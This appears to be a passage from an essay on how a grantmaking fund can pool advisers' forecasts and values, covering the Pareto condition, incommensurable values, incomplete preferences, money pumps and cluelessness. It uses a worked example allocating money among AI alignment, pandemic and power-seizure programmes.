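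### Deciding on somebody else's behalf

*The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (Nehring 2005) shows that a group can overrule its members even when they have identical values. Two business partners are considering an investment that pays ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. They should invest if the chance of both happening is above 10%.

| | First event | Second event | Both | Decision |
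|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner 1 | 90% | 10% | 9% | Don't invest |
| Partner 2 | 10% | 90% | 9% | Don't invest |
| Pooled event by event | 50% | 50% | 25% | Invest |

A fund that uses step-by-step risk models will have the same problem if its experts disagree about the steps. In this example, the geometric mean of the raw probabilities happens to restore agreement, because it gives 30% for each event and 9% for both. But Nehring proves that for some more complicated combinations of events, no rule that pools each event separately and treats all members equally can always respect a decision they share.

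He thinks the right response depends on whose interests are at stake. If the partners are investing their own money, they should follow their shared judgement and refuse. Reasonable people can disagree about probabilities, and people have a right to make mistakes with their own money.

Now suppose they are trustees who invest for a child. Their preferences then matter only as information about what is best for the child. They can't claim a right to make their own mistakes, because the money is the child's. The pooled forecast doesn't insult either of them, since it only summarizes what both believe. Nehring concludes that the case for the Pareto condition is strong for a group with a shared self-interest and weak for one with a shared responsibility.

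He admits that his view has an odd consequence. A single trustee with Partner 1's beliefs should refuse the investment, but if a second trustee joins who would also refuse on their own, the two together should accept it.

A fund in this position should ask why its partners disagree before it trusts the 25%. If it uses each partner's estimate for the event that partner knows most about, the chance of success is 81% when those estimates are both 90%, and 1% when they are both 10%. The fund can't tell from the table alone which case it is in.

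### Which condition a grantmaker should drop

Few funds would want to give up the condition in its simplest form, where members agree about everything and the forecast they share becomes the fund's. They could accept a dictator for beliefs, one person whose forecasts the fund always adopts, and a foundation with one trusted chief forecaster nearly does this. Its decisions will be consistent, but evidence from forecasting tournaments gives little reason to trust one person over a pool.

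Another option is to combine the advisers' overall scores instead of pooling their beliefs and values separately. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's curves do this, as do bargains between moral views. Under this approach the computing programme passes, since both advisers gave it +0.4. Mongin shows that adding up people's expected values always satisfies the Pareto condition, and that the sum has the form of a Bayesian expected value if an outcome's value may depend on the state of the world.

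The drawback is that nobody can tell what the fund believes. In the computing programme, the advisers' probability-weighted values add up to 0.4 if the threat is real and 0.4 if it isn't. The fund might think that the threat has a 50% chance and that the programme is worth 0.8 either way. It could equally think that the threat has an 80% chance and that the programme is worth 0.5 if it is real and 2 if not. Both descriptions fit all of the fund's choices, so when a better forecast of the threat comes in, the fund has no probability of its own to replace.

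Mongin thinks this gives up too much, because little remains of Bayesianism without definite probabilities. He also tests a compromise that lets values vary with the state but adds a way to determine each person's probabilities, and it leads to similar impossibility results.

That leaves the Pareto condition, which is the right one for most grantmakers to weaken. They spend money on behalf of people who could die in a pandemic or lose control of their government, so they are closer to trustees than to business partners. They also have to explain their grants. If a fund paid for the computing programme, its only explanation would be that one adviser thought the threat was real and the other thought it wasn't.

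The fund can weaken the condition and still respect agreements among its advisers. When X and Y both prefer a budget spent entirely on alignment work to the half-and-half split, they are using the same pooled forecast, so their agreement is genuine and the fund should act on it. In 2014, Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler proposed a test under which an agreement counts only if some single set of probabilities would lead everyone to it. The computing programme fails this test because one adviser would favour it only if the chance were above two thirds, and the other only if it were below one third.

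There is less reason to weaken the condition for a pooled fund whose donors can leave. If two donors want the computing programme for different reasons, they can withdraw their money and pay for it together. A fund manager can object that one of them must be badly wrong about the threat. But it is their money, and if they are buying something for themselves, Nehring would count their choice as closer to self-interest than to trusteeship. Donors who mean to help others have a weaker claim to act on mistaken beliefs without interference.

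### When forecasters and stakeholders are different people

Many funds ask forecasters only for probabilities and stakeholders only for values. Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem assumes that every member of a group has both, and that the group must respect what members prefer overall (the Pareto condition). If the fund ignores the forecasters' values and the stakeholders' forecasts, nobody's overall preference counts, so the Pareto condition does not apply. The fund can then pool each set of answers by any rule without contradicting the theorem.

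But the people the fund consults still have opinions about the grants, and dividing the roles can override those opinions more sharply than averaging does. If the fund takes its forecast from Adviser 1 and its values from Adviser 2, the computing programme scores 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 1 = −1.4, even though both advisers would tell the fund to approve it.

The fund can defend the −1.4 if it has good grounds for trusting Adviser 1 about the threat. Adviser 2 supported the programme only because they thought the threat was unlikely, and would oppose it if they put its probability at 80%. Adviser 1 still supports the programme, but the fund asked them for their forecast, not for their values. The fund is therefore making the decision that Adviser 2 would make with better information.

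This defence depends on the stakeholders accepting the forecast. If they do, everyone whose values count has the same beliefs, and the economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that the Pareto condition then requires only that the group's values be a weighted sum of the members' values. A fund should therefore show stakeholders the pooled forecast and ask whether they will accept it for the grant round, even if they privately doubt it.

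Some stakeholders will refuse to have their values pooled separately from their beliefs. Someone who is sure that AI takeover is likely won't feel represented by a fund that combines their values with a forecast of 0.5%. The fund could let that person argue with the forecasters, or join them and be judged by the same standards. If it quietly gives the person's values more weight instead, the extra weight stands in for their forecast, and other stakeholders can't see this.

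Forecasters may also let their values affect their probabilities once they know that only the probabilities count. Someone who wants money for alignment work can report 10% while believing 5%. On short-range questions, a fund can discourage this by scoring forecasts against what happens. It can't do that for AI takeover, so it should ask forecasters to publish their reasons and not tell them beforehand which probability would change the budget.

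## What to do when values share no scale

Stakeholders who accept the same forecast can still want different budgets. Averaging their valuations settles the budget only if a point on one stakeholder's scale is worth a definite number of points on another's. Coefficient Giving doubts that its worldviews share such a scale, and some philosophers think that even a single person's values can lack one. Without a common scale, a fund can't rank all its options by expected value, but it can still rule out many of them.

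### Incommensurable, unknown or vague

Philosophers use "incommensurable" for several loosely related ideas. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, describes incommensurable things as those that "lack a common measure". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses a stricter definition, which suits a funder's problem: two things are incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good.

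*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that it is options that are incommensurable, not the goals behind them. Saving lives and protecting political freedom are very different goals, but if one grant does more for both than another, it is the better grant.

Incommensurability is easy to confuse with ignorance. If a fund can't choose between two vaccine labs because nobody knows whose vaccine works, the problem is ignorance. One lab may well be the better choice, and a trial could show which.

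Vagueness is harder to distinguish from incommensurability. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs won't settle the question because "bald" has no sharp boundary. "Better" may have borderline cases too. If the comparison between pandemic work and power-seizure work is one of them, it is neither true nor false that pandemic work is better. If the two kinds of work are incommensurable, it is false that either is better and false that they are equally good.

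A fund can reduce ignorance by paying for research and deal with a vague word by deciding how to use it, but neither step would make incommensurable programmes comparable.

### The small-improvement argument

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equal, a slight improvement to the legal career, such as a little more pay, would make it better than the musical one. But it doesn't seem to, so the careers weren't equal. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

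The example fund faces the same situation if it ranks one grant above another only when X and Y both do. Under the geometric pool and constant returns, X prefers $10m of power-seizure work to $10m of pandemic work, and Y prefers the reverse. Adding $100,000 to the pandemic grant changes neither preference. X would switch only if the pandemic grant grew beyond $25m, and Y only if it shrank below $3.7m. So the fund can rank the two grants after a large enough change in the pandemic grant, but not after a small one.

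Raz concluded that such options can't be compared, and that reason permits choosing either. He also thought that refusing to compare some things is part of valuing them. Someone offered money to leave their spouse for a month may be indignant at the idea that companionship has a price. A stakeholder could feel the same about trading political freedom for lives. Ruth Chang objects that his view makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person has joined.

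Chang thinks two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls this fourth relation parity. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart, with each sculptor slightly less creative than the one before. Mozart is comparable to the last sculptor. Chang thinks a small difference in creativity can't make Mozart incomparable to the next sculptor up, so he must be comparable to Michelangelo too. The argument's weak point is that similar reasoning seems to show that plucking out one hair at a time never makes anyone bald.

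John Broome thinks the problem is vagueness. He argues that vagueness and incommensurability can't both exist, and since vagueness clearly does, incommensurability doesn't. His argument relies on a disputed principle about comparisons, and several philosophers have published counterexamples to it. But a weaker claim is enough to cast doubt on Raz's conclusion. *The small improvement argument* (2008) argues that examples like the two careers can't show whether the options are incomparable or whether "better" is just vague.

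These views differ about when a choice is justified. Amartya Sen's standard, maximisation, allows any option that isn't worse than any other available option. Chang requires some positive relation between the options, so she would allow a choice between programmes on a par but not between incomparable ones. If Broome is right, it may be indeterminate which choice is justified. A fund that has to spend its money this year must choose before philosophers agree, and Sen's standard at least allows it to do so.

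### Expected value without completeness

Expected-value theory assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Incommensurable options violate this axiom. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who called it "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory.

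A fund can drop completeness and keep the other axioms. For example, it can keep transitivity, which says that if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. It then has a set of value functions instead of just one:

*A is better than B if every function in the set gives A at least as high an expected value as B, and at least one gives it a higher value*

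The fund may then choose any option that no other available option beats. Real people may depart further from the theory. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports signs of both incomplete and intransitive preferences in its data, and says nobody has tested a model that allows both.

The recorded preferences of X and Y over the fund's programmes are each complete. The gaps appear because the fund wants to respect both people. But asking each of them for one number per outcome may have concealed gaps in their own values. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the same criticism of the data developers use to align AI systems, because people who compare two answers usually have to pick one. A fund can avoid the problem by letting stakeholders answer "I can't compare these" or give a range.

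### What the rule does for the example fund

Let *w* be the weight on X's values, and let the set contain every weighted average of X's scores and Y's. Under the geometric pool:

*alignment work = 2.31*

*pandemic work = 1.2w + 2.7(1 − w) = 2.7 − 1.5w*

*power-seizure work = 3.0w + 1.0(1 − w) = 1.0 + 2.0w*

Pandemic work is best when *w* is below 0.26, alignment work when it is between 0.26 and 0.65, and power-seizure work when it is above 0.65. Each programme is best for some weights, so the rule excludes none of them.

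The result of setting *w* at 0.5 depends on the units in which X and Y score outcomes, so equal weights don't necessarily treat X and Y equally. Suppose Y had multiplied every score by four, scoring takeover at 400, a pandemic at 360 and a seizure of power at 80. This would leave all of Y's preferences unchanged, including preferences between gambles. The table shows the averages at equal weights.

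| Scales | Alignment work | Pandemic work | Power-seizure work | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As X and Y gave them | 2.31 | 1.95 | 2.00 | Alignment work |
| Y's numbers times four | 5.77 | 6.00 | 3.50 | Pandemic work |
| X's numbers times two | 3.46 | 2.55 | 3.50 | Power-seizure work |

Each programme wins under one of these choices of units, even though X's and Y's preferences have not changed. The fund could require both scales to stop at 100, but that is only a convention for writing the numbers.

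The fund can avoid the problem of values that share no scale by describing the thresholds in terms of outcomes. Pandemic work comes first if the fund considers a pandemic at least 77% as bad as a takeover, and power-seizure work comes first if it considers a seizure of power at least 46% as bad. People can argue about those percentages without knowing what scale anyone used.

The rule excludes much more when the fund compares whole budgets. Suppose a budget funds both pandemic and power-seizure work. If returns are constant, moving $1m from each to alignment work raises the budget's value by both X's and Y's standards. So the rule excludes every budget that funds both kinds of work, including the half-and-half split that X and Y would choose separately.

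Comparing whole budgets can count against alignment work too. If the pooled probability of takeover fell to 1.9%, neither of the other programmes alone would beat alignment work by both people's standards, but a budget that gave 55% to pandemic work and 45% to power-seizure work would. It would score 2.01 for X and 1.94 for Y.

### When a coin decides

Uncertainty makes incomplete preferences harder to handle. Suppose a donor offers the example fund a choice between two plans and will toss a coin to decide which programme gets the money.

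| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain plan | $10m for pandemic work | $10m for power-seizure work |
| Sweetened plan | $10.1m for power-seizure work | $10.1m for pandemic work |

Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, introduced this kind of puzzle, now known as opaque sweetening. Both plans give each programme a 50% chance, and the sweetened plan always gives an extra $100,000, so it seems obviously better. But if the coin lands heads, the fund won't think that $10.1m for power-seizure work is better than $10m for pandemic work. It won't prefer the sweetened plan's result if the coin lands tails either. The puzzle is why the fund should prefer a plan when it knows that it won't prefer the result.

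Hare would take the sweetened plan, and so would a fund that uses a set of value functions. The sweetened plan scores 2.12 on X and 1.87 on Y, while the plain plan scores 2.10 and 1.85, so the sweetened plan also scores higher on every weighted average of X and Y.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend this answer in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, replying that people shouldn't always adopt an attitude just because they know they will have it later. Suppose one arrangement pays a bonus if a coin lands heads, and another pays the same bonus if it lands tails. You know you'll prefer one to the other after the toss, but you should be indifferent before it.

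Francis and Gustafsson also give an argument involving an apple, an orange and some poison. Most people would be indifferent between "apple on heads, poison on tails" and "poison on heads, apple on tails". The same goes for the orange and the poison. They show that, given transitivity and a principle that lets people ignore cases where two gambles have the same result, these people must also be indifferent between "apple on heads, orange on tails" and the reverse, even if they can't compare apples with oranges. Swapping heads and tails in the fund's plain plan therefore shouldn't matter, and after the swap the sweetened plan gives more money whichever way the coin lands.

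*Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) also favours comparing options by their chances of each outcome, rather than by what they yield on heads and on tails. Other philosophers disagree, and the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* reports little consensus.

A related problem leads Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, to reject incomparability altogether. They show that if some outcomes are incomparable, a weak Pareto condition for gambles conflicts with the principle that one gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. They reject incomparability rather than either principle because both principles look very plausible.

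Francis and Gustafsson would give up the principle about outcomes instead. They imagine a job that offers $160,000 a year and 35 days of holiday. The alternative is a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with five days. On average the toss gives $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values each extra dollar as much as the last, and likewise each extra day of holiday, should prefer the definite offer, even if they can't say it's better than either of the packages in the toss.

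The example fund's choice has the same form. X and Y both prefer spending everything on alignment work to tossing a coin between the other two programmes, although they don't both prefer alignment work to either programme alone. It would be strange for the fund to toss the coin when both stakeholders expect that to be worse. However, *Hard Choices Made Harder* argues that any decision theory for such preferences must violate at least one of a handful of individually plausible conditions.

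### Ending up worse after a chain of choices

Suppose the example fund has set aside $10m for power-seizure work. A co-funder offers to swap it for $10m of pandemic work, and the fund agrees, since neither is better. Later the co-funder offers $9m of power-seizure work in exchange for the pandemic work. Again neither is better, so the fund agrees. It is now back to funding power-seizure work, but with $9m instead of $10m.

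Philosophers call this kind of case a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* defines it as a case in which a person pays for something they could have kept for free, even though they could foresee every choice. Incomplete preferences may be irrational if they lead people into such losses.

Broome replies that accepting the first swap also meant turning down all the worse versions of power-seizure work. The fund can change its mind later, but it can't stand by both decisions at once. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, people can commit to one and so give themselves a new reason to stick with it. Bradley's *Pick the sugar* uses a choice between a scuba diving holiday and a safari to show that someone can have incomplete preferences and still choose sensibly over time.

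Another reply is that agents with incomplete preferences can look ahead. *Why not subagents* describes a "Caprice Rule" that keeps them out of sequences of trades that leave them worse off. The rule doesn't make their preferences complete, because they can still lack a preference when they face no such sequence. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the philosopher Sami Petersen has also proposed a rule that makes such agents immune to money pumps. Even Francis and Gustafsson, one of whom wrote the standard book on money pumps, concede that the arguments against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best arguments against circular preferences.

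A fund can follow a simple version of these rules by recording the options it has given up and refusing any option worse than one of them. In the example, it would turn down the $9m because it once had $10m for the same programme. The drawback is that its decisions then depend on its history. Another fund with the same values and the same pandemic grant, but no earlier $10m, could reasonably accept the offer. An auditor may find this difference odd, though it harms no one.

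### Does every budget reveal an exchange rate?

A sceptic will say that this makes no practical difference. The sceptic's argument is that the fund has to spend its money, and any allocation implies how much weight it gives a pandemic relative to a seizure of power, so it would be more honest to choose that weight openly.

Economists infer values from choices. If a shopper buys three apples and four oranges when they could have bought five apples and two oranges, an economist concludes that the shopper prefers the first basket. But as *AI Agents and Hard Choices* notes, this method assumes that the shopper's preferences are complete, so it can't show that they are.

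Under constant returns, an observer can often learn little about a fund's weights from its budget. If the example fund gives everything to alignment work, an observer who assumes it maximises some weighted average can conclude only that *w* is between 0.26 and 0.65. If it splits the money between alignment and pandemic work, the observer would have to conclude that *w* is almost exactly 0.26, which is a strangely precise view for anyone to hold.

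The sceptic has a better case when returns diminish. If returns are logarithmic, each budget that survives the rule is best for one particular weight. But a fund that chose the budget for a weight of 0.5 might have been just as content with the one for 0.4. The 0.5 would then reflect only what the fund happened to choose, and using it to overrule the staff's next decision would be a mistake.

Inconsistent choices can waste money, as the sceptic says, but the fund can notice this without an exchange rate by looking at both grants together. When the two grant officers each funded the weaker of two projects, swapping their choices would have been better by both X's standards and Y's.

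### Sets of probabilities and cluelessness

Forecasts can be incomplete in the same way as values. The fund could treat every probability from 0.5% to 10% as reasonable, instead of pooling the two forecasts into one number, and call one programme better only if it scores higher at every probability in that range. By X's values, power-seizure work then beats pandemic work, but neither can be ranked against alignment work, which scores anywhere from 0.5 to 10. The half-and-half split also becomes an option again, because it beats alignment work whenever the probability of takeover is low enough. If the range ran from 3.1% to 10% instead, alignment work would win by both X's and Y's values.

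*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the long-run effects of everything we do, using Andreas Mogensen's example of two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation saves children's lives with mosquito nets, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children. Saving lives may also affect population growth, and through it the economy, the environment and politics, for a very long time. The table uses the paper's invented values.

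| | Child saved from malaria | Child granted a wish | Future if resources run out | Future if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria donation | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Wish donation | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

With the wish donation, resources have a 30% chance of running out, so its expected value is 6. With the malaria donation, the chance ranges from 30% to 80%, so its expected value ranges from 15 to −60. Neither donation has the higher expected value at every probability in that range, and both are permissible. The donor is clueless about which is better, even though the malaria donation does ten times as much good for the children it helps.

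The result depends on how wide the range is. The malaria donation is better as long as the chance of running out stays below 36%, so it would be better across a range of 30% to 35%. Here the donor is clueless because the range extends to 80% instead of stopping at 35%. That choice is a judgement, so it is open to the same complaint of arbitrariness that defenders of sets of probabilities make about any single number.

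DiGiovanni (2026) gives a more sweeping version of the argument in *Cluelessness*. To prefer one action to another, an impartial altruist needs some reason to expect its total consequences to be better. But people understand the distant consequences of their actions very crudely, and nobody has thought of some of them. He concludes that impartial concern for all consequences never justifies preferring one action to another. He applies this to AI safety work, which he models as doing good under some reasonable estimates and harm under others. Other values, such as honesty or compassion, can still guide people.

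DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume unknown effects cancel out, because not knowing whether an effect is good or bad is no reason to think the two possibilities are exactly balanced. When people object that they have to choose something, he answers that being forced to choose doesn't give them a reason for either choice.

*Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023) suggests a less drastic view, in which a person can have a single best estimate and also know that new evidence could easily change it. A fund that saw its 2.31% this way would still act on the number, while spending more on research that might change it. This view seems a better description of most funders' position on threats in the next few decades. It's less convincing for effects over millions of years, where it's hard to imagine what research would help.

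The debate is still open. One objection in DiGiovanni's table is that some actions are obviously better than others, and he replies that nobody can see the total consequences of an action directly. During the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* in August 2026, people argued against his view in an essay competition with a special prize of up to $50,000. It drew 76 entries, according to *Results: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, but the judges didn't award the special prize and said the essays hadn't significantly changed their minds. The judges, DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, have all published work that takes cluelessness seriously, so their verdict is only weak evidence that the objections fail.

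Kollin and colleagues propose bracketing, which means setting aside the effects one is clueless about and deciding based on the rest. It favours the malaria donation. Their rules can rank options in a circle, but they describe a way to apply the rules over time that avoids the resulting losses. They think bracketing favours work with clear near-term benefits over work for the distant future. A fund that adopted it could still pay for all three of its programmes, because a takeover, a pandemic or a seizure of power could each harm people alive today. But the fund would have to drop any part of X's score that reflects fears about the political freedom of people thousands of years from now.

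### Choosing from the budgets that remain

The fund should start by striking out dominated budgets, meaning those that some other budget beats by every value function. It should then report which weights support each of the rest. With logarithmic returns and no other funders, the best budget for each weight looks like this:

| Weight on X's values | Alignment work | Pandemic work | Power-seizure work |
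|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 45% | 17% |
| 0.2 (equal weights if Y's numbers are four times as large) | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 31% | 32% |
| 1 | 35% | 18% | 46% |

At every weight, at least 35% of the money goes to alignment work, 18% to pandemic work and 17% to power-seizure work. The fund can therefore commit about 70% of its money without comparing X's values with Y's, which leaves only the other 30% to argue about.

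Disagreement about the forecast leaves less of the budget agreed than disagreement about values does. If the fund accepts any probability of takeover from 0.5% to 10%, alignment work's share could be anywhere from 11% to 73%, and the part of the budget that everyone accepts falls to about 26%. The fund would probably gain more from improving its forecast than from debating values further.

The fund still needs a second rule for the disputed money, and some obvious candidates don't work. Drawing lots among the three programmes fails, even though it looks fair. Under constant returns, the draw is worth 2.17 on average to X and 2.00 to Y, and both would prefer to spend everything on alignment work, so the fund should already have ruled out the draw.

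The fund could also pick the programme that is best over the widest range of weights. With the original numbers, that is alignment work, which is best for 39% of the range. If Y's numbers are four times as large, pandemic work is best for 59% of the range, so the choice again depends on the units.

Nash bargaining avoids this problem, and so does a simpler rule that gives each stakeholder the same fraction of the score they would get from their favourite budget. Under constant returns, a fund following the simpler rule would spend 88% on alignment work and 12% on power-seizure work, which gives both X and Y about 80% of their best possible score. Multiplying Y's numbers by four doesn't change the split, because it also multiplies Y's best possible score by four.

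The fund could also keep last year's budget unless another one is better by every value function. This rule protects the fund from a series of changes that leave it worse off, and it lets grantees plan ahead, but it can also preserve a split that nobody had a good reason for.

These rules lead to different budgets, so the fund should choose one and publish it before anyone calculates the results. Otherwise the staff can pick whichever rule favours the programme they already wanted.
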